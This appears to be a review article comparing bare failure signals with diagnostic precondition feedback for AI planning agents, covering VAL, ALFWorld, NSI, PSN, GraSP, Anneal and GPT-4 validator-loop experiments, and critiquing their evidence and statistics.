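# Failure nodes and diagnostic feedback in symbolic agent plans, compared with success-or-failure signals

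## Plans, preconditions and the signals an agent gets when it fails

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence or graph of actions meant to take the world from its current state to a goal. Researchers have written programs that produce and check plans since the STRIPS planner of 1971. Language models now also write many plans for household robots and for agents that operate software, and some of these plans fail at a step that is impossible at that moment.

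Systems differ widely in the signal they give the agent after a failure. It may be a score for the whole attempt, a bare notice that something failed, or diagnostic feedback, which states the condition that the step needed and did not have. One would expect diagnostic feedback to help, since "the fridge is shut" is more useful to a person than "no". Experiments disagree on how much it helps a language model, partly because they compare different pairs of signals under the same names.

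### States, actions and valid plans

Take a household agent that has to fetch an apple from a closed fridge and bring it to the table. A predicate is a statement about objects that is true or false, such as is_open(fridge). A state is the set of predicates that are true at a given moment, and anything missing from the set counts as false. At the start the agent stands at the counter with an empty hand:

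s₀ = { at(counter), in(apple, fridge), hand_empty }

Since is_open(fridge) is not in the set, the fridge is closed.

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La et al., 2025) defines an action *a* in the standard way, as three sets of predicates: pre(*a*), the preconditions that must hold before the action can run; add(*a*), the facts it makes true; and del(*a*), the facts it makes false. The apple task needs only three kinds of action.

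| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| go_to(x), starting from y | at(y) | at(x) | at(y) |
| open(fridge) | at(fridge) | is_open(fridge) | nothing |
| take(apple, fridge) | at(fridge), in(apple, fridge), is_open(fridge), hand_empty | holding(apple) | in(apple, fridge), hand_empty |

If every precondition of *a* is in the state *s*, the action runs and the next state is

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

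In words: strike out what the action deletes, then write in what it adds.

Suppose the agent proposes go_to(fridge), take(apple, fridge), go_to(table). Step 1 needs at(counter), which is in s₀, so it runs and gives s₁ = { at(fridge), in(apple, fridge), hand_empty }. Step 2 has four preconditions, and three of them are in s₁. The fourth, is_open(fridge), is the only element of the set difference pre(take) ∖ s₁, so the plan stops at step 2.

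To decide whether step 2 can run, a checker must compare the step's preconditions with the state. The unmet preconditions are the diagnosis, so a checker that returns only "no" discards information it has already computed. Inserting open(fridge) before step 2 lets the plan run to the end and finish in { at(table), is_open(fridge), holding(apple) }, which satisfies the goal.

*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) distinguishes executable plans from valid ones. A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold when the action is due, and valid if its final state also satisfies the goal. If the goal is to have an apple, a plan that only walks the agent to the fridge and then to the table is executable but not valid. No step in that plan fails, so the only failure to report is the unmet goal.

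### Five signals for one closed fridge

Suppose the agent calls its first two actions as a single skill, get(apple, fridge), where a skill is a reusable program that carries out several actions in one call. It then walks to the table. Suppose also that it lacks either a reliable list of preconditions or a full view of the state. (With both, it could compute the set difference itself, and the single word "failed" would be enough.)

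Before the agent gets any feedback, five repairs look reasonable. It could find another way to reach the fridge, free its hand, look for the apple somewhere else, open the fridge, or change how it gets from the fridge to the table. The house has one apple, and actions have predictable results.

| Signal | What the agent receives | Repairs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end of the task | 0 | all five |
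| Failure of the skill | get(apple, fridge): failed | reach the fridge another way, free the hand, look elsewhere, open the fridge |
| Number of the failed step | step 2 failed | free the hand, look elsewhere, open the fridge |
| Unmet precondition | step 2 failed: is_open(fridge) is false | open the fridge |
| Unmet precondition and admissible alternatives | the same, plus: open(fridge), go_to(counter), go_to(table) | open the fridge, with an action that can run now |

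The reward lets the agent rule out only repeating the same plan from the same starting state. The skill's notice also lets it rule out repairs that change only the walk to the table. With the step number, the agent can discard every plan that begins with the same two actions, and it no longer needs to reconsider the route to the fridge.

Once the message contains is_open(fridge), the agent can rule out every plan that reaches the take action with the door shut, including one that frees the hand first. The table is valid only if the message lists all the step's unmet preconditions. If the checker stops at the first false one, hand_empty may also be false even though the message omits it, and the agent may open the fridge and fail again.

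The list of admissible alternatives, meaning the actions that can run in the state where the failure occurred, shows whether the agent can carry out a given remedy immediately. If the fridge is locked and open(fridge) requires it to be unlocked, an agent told only that the precondition is_open(fridge) failed would try to open the fridge and fail again. A list that omits open(fridge) rules out that attempt. But admissible actions don't necessarily help fix the failure. Walking back to the counter is admissible but useless, and if the key is in a drawer in another room, the list may not include any action involving the key.

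An agent can also succeed without the diagnosis if it can start afresh after each attempt and keeps trying. It can try the five repairs in turn and will open the fridge by the fifth try at the latest. Diagnostic feedback then reduces the number of attempts but doesn't change the final success rate. It does change the success rate when attempts are limited or use a lot of resources, when a failed attempt does damage, or when the agent would not think of the right repair on its own.

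### How VAL names the condition

VAL is a program outside the model that checks a plan against formal rules. It was built for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. The rules are written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which the planning community adopted as a shared notation in 1998. VAL can also handle actions with durations and quantities that change continuously, such as the charge of a battery. For a plain sequence of actions, it automates the check done by hand in the fridge example. It starts from the initial state, tests the preconditions of each action, updates the state, and compares the last state with the goal.

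The settings determine how much of this the user sees. By default, VAL reports only that the plan has failed. A verbose mode names the actions that failed. Howey and colleagues considered even this of limited use, because a long precondition can fail on one small part. In their example, the action that starts a factory machine has a complicated precondition, which fails because nobody has switched the machine on.

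They therefore added repair advice, which VAL derives from the precondition and the state by a few rules. If a predicate must be true but is false, the advice is to set it to true. If it must be false but is true, the advice is to set it to false. A predicate that already has the required value yields no advice. For a conjunction, VAL collects the advice for every part that fails, and the planner must follow all of it. For a disjunction, following one item is enough. For example, a two-handed robot that needs its left or its right hand free gets both options and can choose either. In the apple plan, three of the four preconditions already hold, so the only advice is "set is_open(fridge) to true". The advice is complete for the failed action, as assumed in the table of signals.

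Verma and colleagues give a real example from Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a robot arm stacks blocks. In the plan, the arm picks up block b, stacks it on c, and then tries to stack a on b without having picked up a. VAL lists the predicates that each of the first two steps deletes and adds. At the third step, it reports an unsatisfied precondition in (stack a b) and advises, "Set (holding a) to true".

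A language model usually gets reworded feedback. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes a message with the step number, a statement that the step is not executable, and a list of the unmet preconditions, translated from PDDL into English with a prompt. The paper also describes feedback on two other kinds of error, unmet goal conditions and invalid parameters. A command that refers to a second fridge in a kitchen with only one would have an invalid parameter.

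Some systems report errors beyond the first. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), the short form of the verifier's message reports only the one unmet precondition at step 3, while the full form adds another at step 5 and an unmet goal. The longer message is not always more informative. To judge step 5, a checker has to assume something about the state after step 3 failed, and later errors may be consequences of the earlier one. A full report on the apple plan would add that holding(apple) is false at the end, which is true but does not identify a second fault.

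The two studies also use the term "binary feedback" differently. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) use it for a message that gives only the validity of the whole plan. The sample of binary feedback that Verma and colleagues print contains the trace of the successful steps and the name of the failed action, and their detailed version adds repair advice and a written explanation. The baseline in a comparison of "binary" with "detailed" feedback therefore corresponds to the top of the fridge table in the first study and to the middle in the second.

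### An uninformative reply: ALFWorld

The household benchmark ALFWorld, which many studies of language-model agents use, returns the uninformative message "Nothing happens" when a command fails. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns six types of household task into text games in which the agent types commands such as "open fridge 1". The game engine stores the state of the game as PDDL predicates. In the paper's example, a player is beside a closed microwave with a mug inside, and the command to open it replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave). The engine therefore already holds facts it could use to explain why a command failed.

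*Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure* (Kruengkrai and Yoshino, 2025) shows that an agent gets this one sentence whether it tries to close a side table, take a pencil that is not there, or walk to a second sofa in a room with only one. The reward doesn't distinguish these failures either, because it is 0 after every step, successful or not, until the step that completes the task, when it is 1.

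"Nothing happens" gives the agent about as much information as the number of the failed step in the fridge example. The agent issues one command at a time, so it knows which command failed but not why. It can't even be certain that the command failed, because the same reply follows a command that runs but changes nothing. Shridhar and colleagues noticed the effect on their agent, BUTLER, which tended to repeat the same wrong command when it always picked the most probable one. They therefore had the agent respond to a failure by generating alternative commands and trying the five top-ranked ones in order until one works.

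ALFWorld gives the agent more help with the apple task than this suggests. When the agent arrives at a closed container, the game's text says that it is closed, so an agent that still has that line in its context has the missing predicate before it tries to take the apple. The text version can also supply the admissible alternatives as a list of currently valid commands. A sample agent in the ALFWorld code repository picks from this list at random, but BUTLER does not use it. Anyone comparing error messages on this benchmark has to check which of these other sources the agent could see.

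### Who detects, who names the cause, who chooses the remedy

Recovering from a failure requires detecting that a step failed, identifying the cause and choosing a response. A single program, several programs or a person can do these jobs. VAL run without options only detects the failure. With repair advice, it also identifies the cause, but Howey and colleagues state that the advice does not indicate which actions would bring about the missing condition. In the worst case, choosing those actions is as hard as planning from scratch.

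Howey, Long and Fox did let VAL make part of the choice where it was easy. Their 2005 paper, *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, works through a plan for Beagle 2, a Mars lander lost in December 2003, in which the lander's arm would photograph a rock and then examine it under a microscope. VAL found that the microscope would be out of focus and in the wrong place. Only one action could focus it, so VAL added that action, and it also proposed an arm movement. The movement came too late. In the next round VAL scheduled it earlier, but it then conflicted with a close-up photograph that needed the arm to stay still. In a further round VAL moved the photograph 99 seconds earlier and delayed three other actions by 66 seconds, and the plan passed. The human operator could accept or reject the changes at each round. When the same plan began with a nearly empty battery,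 VAL correctly identified the violated condition but could not suggest a repair. The plan needed all its activity moved to later in the day, which VAL's repair routines could not do.

A program can also do all three jobs without the language model. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checks a household robot's plan against a graph of rooms, objects and their relations before the robot moves. One precondition is that any container around the target must be open. When the violated precondition determines the correction, the program edits the plan itself. For the remaining errors, it sends the language model a description of the failure. A closed fridge seems to be an error the program would fix itself, and the robot would then also have to shut the door, because the graph tracks which containers a plan has opened. With the small model Qwen3-8B, success on 100 long household tasks rose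 from 41.2% to 91.8%. This large gain from explicit preconditions can't be credited to diagnostic feedback, because many of the diagnoses never reached the model.

In other systems, the language model critiques its own plan or supplies the facts that a program reasons from. The self-critique messages in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* name an action and a missing condition, as the verifier's messages do, but either may be wrong. In the learned skills of *Lifting Traces to Logic* (Shao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a failure node returns the reason for the failure, but a language model reads the observations and fills in the predicates. Formal validators also depend on their inputs. VAL's results are only as accurate as the PDDL description it receives, and Wang and colleagues therefore separate the robot's believed graph from the hidden physical state. If the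 graph lists the fridge as open when it is shut, the plan passes the check but the robot's hand hits the door.

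## Failure nodes in learned skills: Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction

VAL can report an unmet precondition because a person has written the preconditions of every action. Agents that play text games or shop on websites rarely have such a list. In Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction (NSI), Shao and colleagues use a language model to infer the conditions from a few recordings of completed tasks. The resulting skills test conditions as they run. A skill that can't continue stops at a failure node, which returns a reason.

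Some earlier systems learned skills as fixed scripts. A script such as "open the fridge, take the apple" plays back both actions whether or not the fridge contains an apple. An NSI skill can check for the apple after opening the fridge and search elsewhere if it isn't there.

### What a skill contains

An NSI skill has three parts, written (θ, φ, G). The parameters θ are the values the agent fills in when it calls the skill, such as the type of item and the place to look. The language model φ turns observations into predicates. The graph G is made of nodes that an ordinary program, the interpreter, follows from start to exit.

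While a skill runs, the language model is used only to update the known facts. After each action, it receives those facts, the action and the new text from the environment, and lists which facts to add and remove. If the text is "You pick up the mug 1 from the dresser 1", the model adds holding(mug_1) and removes contains(dresser_1, mug_1). A planner's action definitions have the same add and delete lists, but a planner uses them to predict the next state, while NSI fills them in after the action from what the environment reports.

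The graph has five kinds of node:

| Node | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | finds an object that meets a condition and stores it under a name | target = an apple that is in the fridge |
| Check | tests a condition and picks one of two branches | is the fridge closed? |
| Loop | repeats some nodes for each object in a list | for each cabinet |
| Action | sends one command to the environment | take target from the fridge |
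| Terminal | ends the skill, with success or with failure and a diagnosis | no apple found |

Only action nodes affect the environment. The other nodes read the predicates and the stored names, and the same predicates always lead to the same branch. When a skill fails, the interpreter therefore has a record of the node it reached and the objects bound to each name. A language model that chooses each action in free text leaves no comparable record.

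### Learning the conditions from successful runs

Shao and colleagues used only two recorded demonstrations for each of ALFWorld's six task types, one completed purchase for the shopping benchmark WebShop, and three one-level crafting tasks for TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft crafting. A language model splits the recordings into sub-goals of two to five steps and drafts a program for each sub-goal.

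To test a draft, one would like to put the agent back into a recorded state and run the program. Shao and colleagues consider this often infeasible, so they compare the program with the recording. Starting from a recorded state, the interpreter runs the program on the recorded observations, and every action it produces must match what the demonstrator did next. Checks and lookups produce no action, so the comparison ignores them. The states from which the program passes this test form its region of consistency, R(π, τ), for program π and recording τ. The system searches for the program that maximizes

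Σ |R(π, τ)| − λ|π|

where the sum runs over the recordings, |π| is the complexity of the program and λ sets how heavily complexity counts against it. The second term discourages a program that simply memorizes every recording.

When a draft fails from a recorded state, the language model edits it. For example, if one recording contains an open(fridge) action and another doesn't because the door was already open, the model looks for a predicate that separates the two cases and inserts the check is_closed(fridge). It can also replace a specific object with a parameter, fold repeated steps into a loop, or copy part of another program. The system first fits a program to each recording and then merges these programs, starting with the one that the shared version covers worst. It keeps a merged version only if the region of consistency grows.

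An NSI skill can check only the conditions that made a difference in a handful of recorded demonstrations, whereas VAL reads a complete precondition for every action. If every recorded item lay in plain view, the data give no reason to check the door. And because every demonstration succeeded, none shows what to do at a failure node.

### From a closed fridge to a new branch

Suppose NSI has learned a skill get(item, place) from such recordings. The skill makes the agent go to the place, check for an item of the right type, and take it. The agent now calls the skill to get an apple from a closed fridge.

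| Node reached | What happens |
|---|---|
| Action: go to place | The game reports that the fridge is closed. The language model adds locates(fridge) and is_closed(fridge). |
| Check: does place contain an item of this type? | No predicate puts an apple in the fridge, so the interpreter takes the "no" branch. |
| Failure node | The skill stops and returns a diagnosis. |

Shao and colleagues give a sample diagnosis for a shut fridge, made up of the predicate is_closed(fridge) and a remark that the agent can't be sure what is inside. A language model planner uses the diagnosis to write a corrective plan, which must lead from the state where the skill stopped to the original sub-goal. The plan may call other skills or use single actions. For the fridge, the plan would be open(fridge) and then take(apple, fridge).

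Another of the paper's sample diagnoses reports that the target was not found after navigation, and its formula means that no object is an apple. In the closed-fridge case, that message would also match the known facts, but it would probably lead the agent to search other rooms. "No apple" means only that the agent has not seen one, because missing facts count as false and the agent sees one place at a time. So a diagnosis can match the agent's list of facts and still suggest the wrong repair.

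If the corrective plan succeeds, the language model uses the same editing operations as before to turn it into a small piece of graph and attach it at the failure node, a step that Shao and colleagues call grafting. In the example, the "no" branch would now lead to a new check, is_closed(place). If the place is closed, the skill opens it and looks again; otherwise, it still fails. On the next call, the skill can open the door without calling the planner. Because place is a parameter, the new branch would also work for a closed cabinet. Some robot planners grow behaviour trees in a similar way, by replacing a failed condition with actions that achieve it.

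A new branch is tentative at first and becomes permanent only if it keeps resolving the same failure in later encounters. This precaution is reasonable, since a single recovery may have worked for reasons specific to one kitchen. Shao and colleagues don't specify how many successes are enough, and they illustrate the process with examples but don't count how many branches became permanent.

### When the corrective plan fails

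When a recovery fails, Shao and colleagues take it to mean that the agent cannot reach the sub-goal from that state. The system then narrows the skill's docstring, the short description the planner reads when deciding which skill to call, to exclude that situation. Grafting and narrowing together are called honing.

This conclusion is too strong. A corrective plan is one attempt by a language model, and it can fail because the plan was bad. If the fridge is locked and the key is in another room, an agent that tries the door and gives up hasn't shown that the apple is out of reach.

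The diagnosis may also be wrong. For example, if the language model misreads the text and records an open fridge as closed, the agent tries to open a door that is already open. If it then gives up, the system excludes a situation that the skill could have handled.

Such a mistake would be hard to correct. Once the description excludes a situation, the planner has little reason to call the skill there, so the skill won't get the successful run that would expose the error. Shao and colleagues describe a trial period for new branches but not for exclusions.

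Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction doesn't report how often the language model misreads an observation. Such errors are probably rare in ALFWorld, because the game produces its text from fixed patterns and the prompt lists which phrases support which predicate. Observations are harder to interpret in WebShop, where one predicate holds if a search result matches everything in the customer's request except the price. The language model has to judge, for example, whether "navy" satisfies a request for dark blue. If it judges wrongly, the interpreter will follow the wrong branch without reporting an error.

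### Results with and without honing

Shao and colleagues ran every method with GPT-4o at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly repeatable. They tested the methods on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, purchases in WebShop's simulated store, and 200 TextCraft tasks. The TextCraft tasks required recipes nested two to four levels deep, while the demonstrations used recipes with only one level.

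The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion adds written notes on past failures. ASI learns skills as fixed scripts. AWM stores workflows from successful runs as text. Its offline version uses only the demonstrations, while the other version also uses its own runs during the test.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
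| ReAct | 85.8 | 20.0 | 62.0 |
| Reflexion | 84.3 | 23.0 | 59.0 |
| ASI | 70.6 | 7.5 | 77.8 |
| AWM, offline | 88.6 | 32.2 | 66.3 |
| AWM | 91.3 | 30.0 | 92.5 |
| NSI without online honing | 93.5 | 30.5 | 78.5 |
| NSI | 98.0 | 44.5 | 95.2 |

Honing added 4.5 points on ALFWorld (about six more household tasks per run), 14.0 on WebShop and 16.7 on TextCraft (about 33 more crafting tasks per run). Without honing, NSI led AWM by 2.2 points on ALFWorld and half a point on WebShop, and trailed it by 14 points on TextCraft. Its final lead on WebShop and TextCraft came almost entirely from what it learned while working on the tasks.

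AWM also learns during the test, but without failure nodes. On TextCraft it gained 26.2 points over its offline version, more than NSI gained from honing. An agent can evidently improve a lot on that benchmark by saving what worked, so NSI's TextCraft result is weak evidence that diagnoses help. On WebShop, learning online didn't help AWM (30.0 online against 32.2 offline), while NSI's success rate rose by almost half. Something in how NSI learns from its runs seems to have mattered there, though it may have been the grafted branches more than the wording of the failure.

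The results don't separate the value of the diagnosis from the value of saving repairs. No run replaced the diagnosis with a bare notice of failure, and Shao and colleagues don't specify whether the version without honing still received diagnoses. If it did, the gap between the versions with and without honing measures the value of saving repairs; otherwise, it also includes the value of the diagnosis. One could settle this by testing four versions of the system, in which skills return either a diagnosis or just "failed", each with and without saved repairs.

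The printed prompts don't settle this either. In the template the language model uses to build each graph, the failure exit only sets a success flag to false. The interpreter may add the reason, since it has access to the last check and the objects involved, and Shao and colleagues describe the diagnosis as automatic. The prompt for choosing the next action has a slot for an error from checking the action, with no explanation of what goes into it. The appendix contains no prompt for writing a corrective plan or refining a skill.

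That same prompt also lists all current facts, so after the closed-fridge failure it would include is_closed(fridge) even if the skill had returned only "failed". The planner would still have to work out which fact caused the failure, but a strong model may do that easily when the list is short. The diagnosis might then add very little in ALFWorld.

Each call to an NSI skill carries out about 7.4 actions on average, at least twice as many as a call to an ASI skill. If the only feedback is that the call failed, there are more possible points of failure than for an agent that issues one command at a time. The long skills also seem to help with long tasks. The baselines completed no tasks of more than 22 steps, while NSI completed some of about 50 steps. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the planner having fewer decisions to make.

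### Finding the fault when skills call other skills

A failure node marks where one skill stopped, but the fault may lie in another skill that it called. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) presents a system for this problem, the Programmatic Skill Network (PSN), tested mainly in Minecraft. Each skill is a JavaScript program with preconditions and effects. PSN logs every skill that runs, the state before and after it, and whether it succeeded.

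After a failure, the system makes two passes through the skills in the log. In the first, a language model proposes a change to the top-level skill and writes feedback for each skill that the top-level skill called. The model then repeats this one level down. In the second pass, the system edits the code from the bottom up, so that it can take changes to the called skills into account when it edits the skill that calls them. Skills that didn't run during the failed attempt stay as they are.

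One repair resembles the fridge case. A skill for smelting metal failed because it assumed that a crafting table and a furnace were nearby. The system added a check for both and steps to find or build whichever was missing. Another repair fixed faults in two skills. A skill for collecting iron and fuel called a second skill to get the fuel, then carried on without checking that there was any. The second skill could finish without getting the fuel the first one needed. The system changed the second skill to look for specific fuels and the first to confirm that it had coal or charcoal before going on. A single failure node in the calling skill could have reported the missing fuel, but it wouldn't have shown that the called skill needed work.

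NSI protects its skills by putting new branches on trial. PSN makes edits less likely as a skill becomes reliable. The probability of an update is

P(update) = 0.9 · σ(5 · (0.6 − V)) + 0.1

Here V is the skill's success rate minus an uncertainty term that shrinks as the skill runs more often, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the system attributes a failure to a skill, it edits the skill about 96% of the time if V = 0 and about 21% of the time if V = 1. A mistaken diagnosis is therefore fairly unlikely to change a skill that nearly always works, but a real fault in that skill will also take longer to fix.

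Shi and colleagues measured how many iterations PSN needed to make wooden, stone, iron and diamond tools. With GPT-5 mini, PSN made a diamond tool in all three runs, after an average of 51 iterations. Without the component that diagnoses and repairs skills, it never made one. Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent with a flat library of skills, also failed to make one in all three of its runs with the same model. Removing the component made almost no difference for wooden and stone tools, but raised the average for iron tools from 19 iterations to 25.

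Repair seems to matter most for long chains of dependent skills, where one would expect small faults to add up, but with three runs per condition the size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison also removed diagnosis and repair together, so it doesn't separate their effects. A version that rewrote the top-level skill after every failure, without locating the fault, might also have made diamond tools.

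*SkillTracer* applies a similar idea to long tasks on websites. It represents a skill as a hierarchy of steps with transitions that a program can verify, traces a failure to particular steps, and revises only those. It stores failure patterns in a persistent graph for use in later tasks. Its success rate was on average 17.7% higher than that of strong baselines, and up to 56.3% higher in tests across domains. These figures compare whole agents, so they don't show how much the tracing contributed.

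### Repairing the plan for a single task

NSI and PSN both change the skill, whereas *GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the skills unchanged and repairs the plan that combines them. The system retrieves skills that look relevant to a task and arranges them in a graph whose connections show which skills provide preconditions or inputs for others. It checks each skill's preconditions before running it and the results afterwards. If a check fails, the system records the skill, the type of failure, a message and the current state.

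GraSP finds a skill's missing preconditions with the same set difference as in the fridge example. It has five repair operations. InsertPrereq adds skills that make the missing conditions true, and the others change the skill's arguments, substitute another skill, rearrange nearby connections, or skip a skill whose results already hold. A repair can change only the part of the graph near the failure, typically four or five skills in ALFWorld. If no repair works, the system replans the rest of the task, and if that fails too, it falls back to ReAct.

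After a failed precondition, GraSP's repairs rescued the task 84.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for replanning everything. The effect on overall results was much smaller. With DeepSeek V3.2 on ALFWorld, the full system scored 80.6, compared with 78.6 without local repair and 77.4 with global replanning in its place. The effect was smaller because 35% to 58% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, succeeded without any repair, and the fallbacks caught some of the failures that local repair would have handled.

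Xia and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a plan, and they don't describe withholding the failure record from the system that replanned globally. The 84.2% therefore may not isolate the effect of knowing the missing precondition. Part of the gain may come from leaving the working parts of the plan unchanged.

GraSP's ALFWorld scores are also not comparable with NSI's. ReAct, a baseline in both papers, completed 85.8% of the tasks in Shao and colleagues' test. In Xia and colleagues' tests, it scored between 45.7 and 66.4 on "seen" household tasks, depending on the language model. This gap between the two set-ups is larger than most of the effects either paper reports.

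A GraSP repair lasts only for the current task. Xia and colleagues describe no step that writes an inserted prerequisite back into the skill library. The system stores successful runs and uses them to choose skills, so it may retrieve a better set next time. Otherwise it has to rediscover the missing prerequisite, such as opening a closed fridge, in the next kitchen.

### Testing whether a repair lasts

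An agent can have a high success rate without fixing anything, because it may work around the same problem on every task. Hakim, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ANNEAL*, designed a test that distinguishes fixing a problem from working around it. Their system, Anneal, plans with operators, which are action definitions with preconditions, effects and costs. When an operator fails, Anneal tries to correct the definition.

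The repair has six stages:

1. Anneal scores the operators by how likely each is to have caused the failure and picks the top one.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the operator, the relevant facts and the error, and proposes a patch. The patch may add a precondition, refine an effect or update the format of a tool call. Nothing else is allowed.
3. A formula scores the patch for plausibility, logical consistency, usefulness on up to 20 similar past failures, and risk.
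4. Two sets of rules can veto it, one for prohibited or obligatory actions and one for changes with effects that are too wide or too hard to trace.
5. The patched operator runs in up to eight sandboxed trials and has to pass at least 80% of them.
6. Anneal commits the patch or discards it. It can later undo a committed patch that performs badly.

In one example, a hotel booking fails because the company card is blocked. Anneal adds a precondition about blocked cards to the booking operator, and the planner then finds another way to pay. NSI would add a branch to handle the failure after it occurs, whereas Anneal's precondition keeps the planner from making the failing call. This is similar to how NSI narrows a skill's description, except that Anneal checks the new condition before adopting it.

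For the main test, Hakim and colleagues gave each agent 12 travel tasks. In the first three, a change to the flight-booking interface made the old call fail. Three unrelated tasks followed, then six more with the same fault. They compared Anneal with ReAct, Reflexion and a third agent that also keeps written reflections from earlier tasks. All four agents completed the last six tasks, but only Anneal, which had patched the operator after the first failure, did so without hitting the booking error again. Over the whole test, Anneal hit the error once and each of the other agents hit it nine times.

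Results were similar over 14 tasks in an online shop whose order form had changed. On the last six, the order error recurred 83.3% of the time for ReAct, 72.2% for Reflexion and never for Anneal. Reflexion still completed 97.6% of all 14 tasks by finding ways around the error. Hakim and colleagues then reworded the later instructions so that they shared few words with the earlier ones. The error appeared in 0 of 18 tasks for Anneal, 7 of 18 for Reflexion and 11 of 18 for ReAct.

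The zero is less surprising given that Hakim and colleagues injected the faults themselves, and each was of a kind that Anneal's patches can fix. The other agents had no operator definition to edit, so they could avoid the error only by remembering to act differently. Still, the test shows that written reflections often fail to prevent a known error, even when the agent can recover from it every time. A patch for one operator also doesn't carry over to a similar operator whose fields have different names, and Anneal can't restructure a workflow or invent a new operator.

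Lasting repairs had less effect on whether the agent finished its tasks. In ordinary runs of 25 shop tasks, Reflexion completed 98.7% without lasting repairs, and Anneal completed 94.7%. Removing the repair process from Anneal lowered its completion rate to 68.0% in the shop and from 100% to 96% in travel planning, but made no difference in a noisier version of the travel tasks. As with the other systems, no version of Anneal kept the repair process but removed the error message.

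A wrong repair can do more harm if it persists after the task. Hakim and colleagues checked for side effects by running valid tasks before and after patching, and all 30 tasks in each condition succeeded both times. Their routine runs barely tested the safeguards, because Anneal accepted every patch it proposed and never had to undo one. So they added six shop tasks in which the fix required changing how the agent logs in. With the safeguards on, Anneal referred the patch to a human all six times and completed none of the tasks. With them off, it committed the patch on the first task and completed all six.

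## GPT-4 with a plan validator: "wrong" or the unmet precondition

None of the work on skill-learning systems compared a diagnosis with a bare notice of failure. Researchers at Arizona State University made that comparison with GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that the content of the feedback hardly mattered. Their results fit that conclusion for three of the four kinds of problem they tried, but in ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved far more problems when the feedback named the unmet precondition.

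### The loop and its messages

Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules of Blocksworld in English, one solved example and a new problem. GPT-4 wrote a complete plan, and the plan validator VAL checked it. If the plan was invalid, a program sent GPT-4 a message about it and asked for another. The loop ended when VAL accepted a plan or after 15 rounds. No blocks moved during the loop, so GPT-4 always planned from the original state, and the only consequence of an invalid plan was another query.

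The experiment varied the validator's message. In one of the group's samples, step 7 of the plan is to pick up a red block with another block on top of it.

| Feedback | What GPT-4 learns |
|---|---|
| Binary | The plan is invalid. |
| First error | The same, plus: step 7, "pick up the red block", has an unmet precondition, "the red block is clear". |
| All errors | The same, plus: at step 8 the orange block is not clear, and at step 11 the yellow block is not on the table. |

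If a plan ran to the end but missed the goal, the first-error message listed the unmet goal conditions instead.

GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems on its first attempt. In the loop, it solved 37 of 50 with binary feedback and 43 of 50 whether it received the first error or all errors. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the amount of feedback had minimal influence.

Fifty problems are too few to tell whether naming the unmet precondition has no effect or a large one. First-error feedback did 12 points better than binary feedback. Treating the two groups as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points in favour of binary feedback to about 28 points in favour of first-error feedback. The diagnosis may also have saved some queries, since the average number of rounds fell from 5.4 to 4.2.

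### Four kinds of problem

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, the group extended the test to 100 problems in each of four domains. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names of the actions and predicates with unrelated words. In graph colouring, the model must give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. In the Game of 24, it must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. VAL checked the plans, and simple programs checked the other answers.

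The table shows how many of the 100 problems GPT-4 solved. In the last two columns, it received no feedback and tried 15 or 25 times.

| Domain | One attempt | Binary | First error | All errors | 15 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | not tested | 28 | 42 |

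In Blocksworld, the first-error message raised the score from 60 to 87. The 95% interval for that gain is about 15 to 39 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper finds "very little difference" between the kinds of feedback, which is true of three of the rows, but its discussion does not address the Blocksworld gain.

The other rows also provide weaker evidence of no effect than they appear to. In graph colouring and the Game of 24, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 13 points, so the experiment could have missed a ten-point benefit. In Mystery Blocksworld, where all the scores are low, a benefit of more than about six points is unlikely. Listing every error never scored higher than naming only the first, but the differences are too small to show that the longer message did harm.

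The 2024 Blocksworld result is probably not an independent replication of the 2023 result. The single-attempt scores are identical, and according to the later paper, preliminary results appeared in two workshop papers. If the original 50 problems were among the 100, GPT-4 solved only 23 of the other 50 with binary feedback. The first experiment would then have happened to use problems on which binary feedback worked unusually well.

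### Trying again without feedback

A loop with a validator gives the model more attempts as well as more information. To separate the two, the researchers sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of its earlier answers, and counted a problem as solved if the validator accepted any answer. In graph colouring, 15 such samples did as well as any kind of feedback. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, had already found in a test on graphs with 10 to 17 points that "blindfolded guessing does just as well as careful, crafted feedback".

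Repeated sampling works only if something can pick out the correct answer. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers instead of asking the validator, GPT-4 solved 42 Blocksworld problems, about the same as with one attempt. Sampling with a validator also uses fewer prompt tokens than the feedback loop, because the prompt stays the same length instead of growing with every failed plan. In the Game of 24, the researchers raised the number of attempts to 150 and solved 70% of the problems. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that searches through partial solutions, had solved 74% at a similar cost.

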